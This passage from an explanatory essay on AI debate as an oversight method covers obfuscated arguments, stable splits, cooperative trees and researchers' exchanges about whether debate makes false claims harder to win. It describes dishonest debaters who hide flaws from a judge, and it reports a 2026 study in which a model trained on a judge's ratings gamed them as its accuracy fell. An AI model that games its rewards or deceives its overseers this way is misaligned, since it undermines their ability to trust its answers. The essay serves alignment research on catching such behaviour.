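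$H$ could also prefer stable splits. If each answer at the bottom is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the root of a tree with $d$ levels of $\rho$-stable splits is wrong with probability at most $\rho^d\varepsilon$. The bound for the 2018 puzzles, in which errors could double at each level, is the case $\rho=2$, where two answers both have to be right. An $H$ who asks for several separate lines of evidence and takes the majority answer can get a lower $\rho$ than one who builds a chain.

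The lines of evidence must actually be independent, though. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, under the older definition, that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible. Their proof uses John von Neumann's method of getting reliable results from unreliable parts by majority vote. They also ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. In a cooperative tree, three lines of evidence could amount to only one if the copies make correlated errors.

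The practice of asking only answerable subquestions is harder for a cooperative tree to borrow, because the theorem assumes that an honest prover follows it. Debate gives the prover a reason to do so, since unanswerable subclaims lose on average. A cooperative tree needs a separate test, such as questions with planted answers. For tasks like finding the best item of some kind, the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving one side more computation and checking whether the answer changes. Similarly, $H$ could rerun a node with ten times the budget. This would not help with factoring, where a search finds nothing until it finds a factor.

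Only the search for errors depends on opposed rewards. The prover studies the estimator's numbers because it earns more reward by picking the least accurate ones, and the estimator improves its numbers because errors reduce its reward. Copies that share the same reward could check random leaves and score the estimates against the results, but they would find a single false leaf no more often than any other spot check would. A developer could add a copy that is rewarded for finding errors, but this would bring back an adversary, and the developer would need to make sure that the adversary and the copy it attacks are about equally capable.

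Adding an opponent also can't correct systematic errors in human judgment. Another reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if people consistently rate gloomy claims as improbable. Irving described both amplification and debate as faster ways of evaluating a large computation that one could in principle carry out in full. The full computation has to be safe, and training then has to reproduce it. Systematic human errors can make the full computation unsafe before any debate starts.

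### Barnes, Pfau and the first training results

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed it would change, but the July 2026 version still has the same title.

Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked Barnes why. He suggested that she might already have known that the problem only affects the acceptance of true claims, in which case most other people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still change their minds, or that she might doubt that the estimator in the proof is efficient enough to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem about true claims. The 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it left open that a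 judge could be safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

The two views hardly disagree about what the theorem shows. A protocol that safely rejects obfuscated arguments is real progress for someone who thought recursive debate would reward lies. But because it also rejects true claims, it leaves the original problem unsolved for someone who wants a model to report everything it knows. A cooperative tree has the same trade-off when $H$ rejects every tree that might be faulty, and nobody knows how many good trees $H$ would reject as well.

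Barnes suggests two ways the problem might be avoided. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because whatever a debater knows usually has a short and stable argument. She thinks it plausible that her own recipe for constructing them fails under fairly weak assumptions, and that the honest debaters in her physics experiments should have relied more on independent evidence. One counterexample is a model that learned to translate without paired sentences, which might know that a translation is right but have no compact argument for it. The second is a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one.

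Pfau agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist is a priority, and he proposed a test. The debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, but the judge can't see it. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue from a sense of what a natural proof looks like. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence here.

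Irving thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted studies with well-trained judges and a demanding standard, such as answering correctly with very high reliability instead of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. They recommend that future experimenters give the two sides different roles, ask explicitly for probabilities, and update the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

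*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, trains language models with a more general form of debate on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model trained directly on a judge model's ratings, the ratings kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models argued against each other to convince the judge, accuracy rose along with the ratings. This is encouraging evidence that an opponent makes it harder to win with answers that merely look good. The experiment doesn't test whether an estimator can learn the probabilities that the theorem guarantees, or what happens when neither side can find the flaw.
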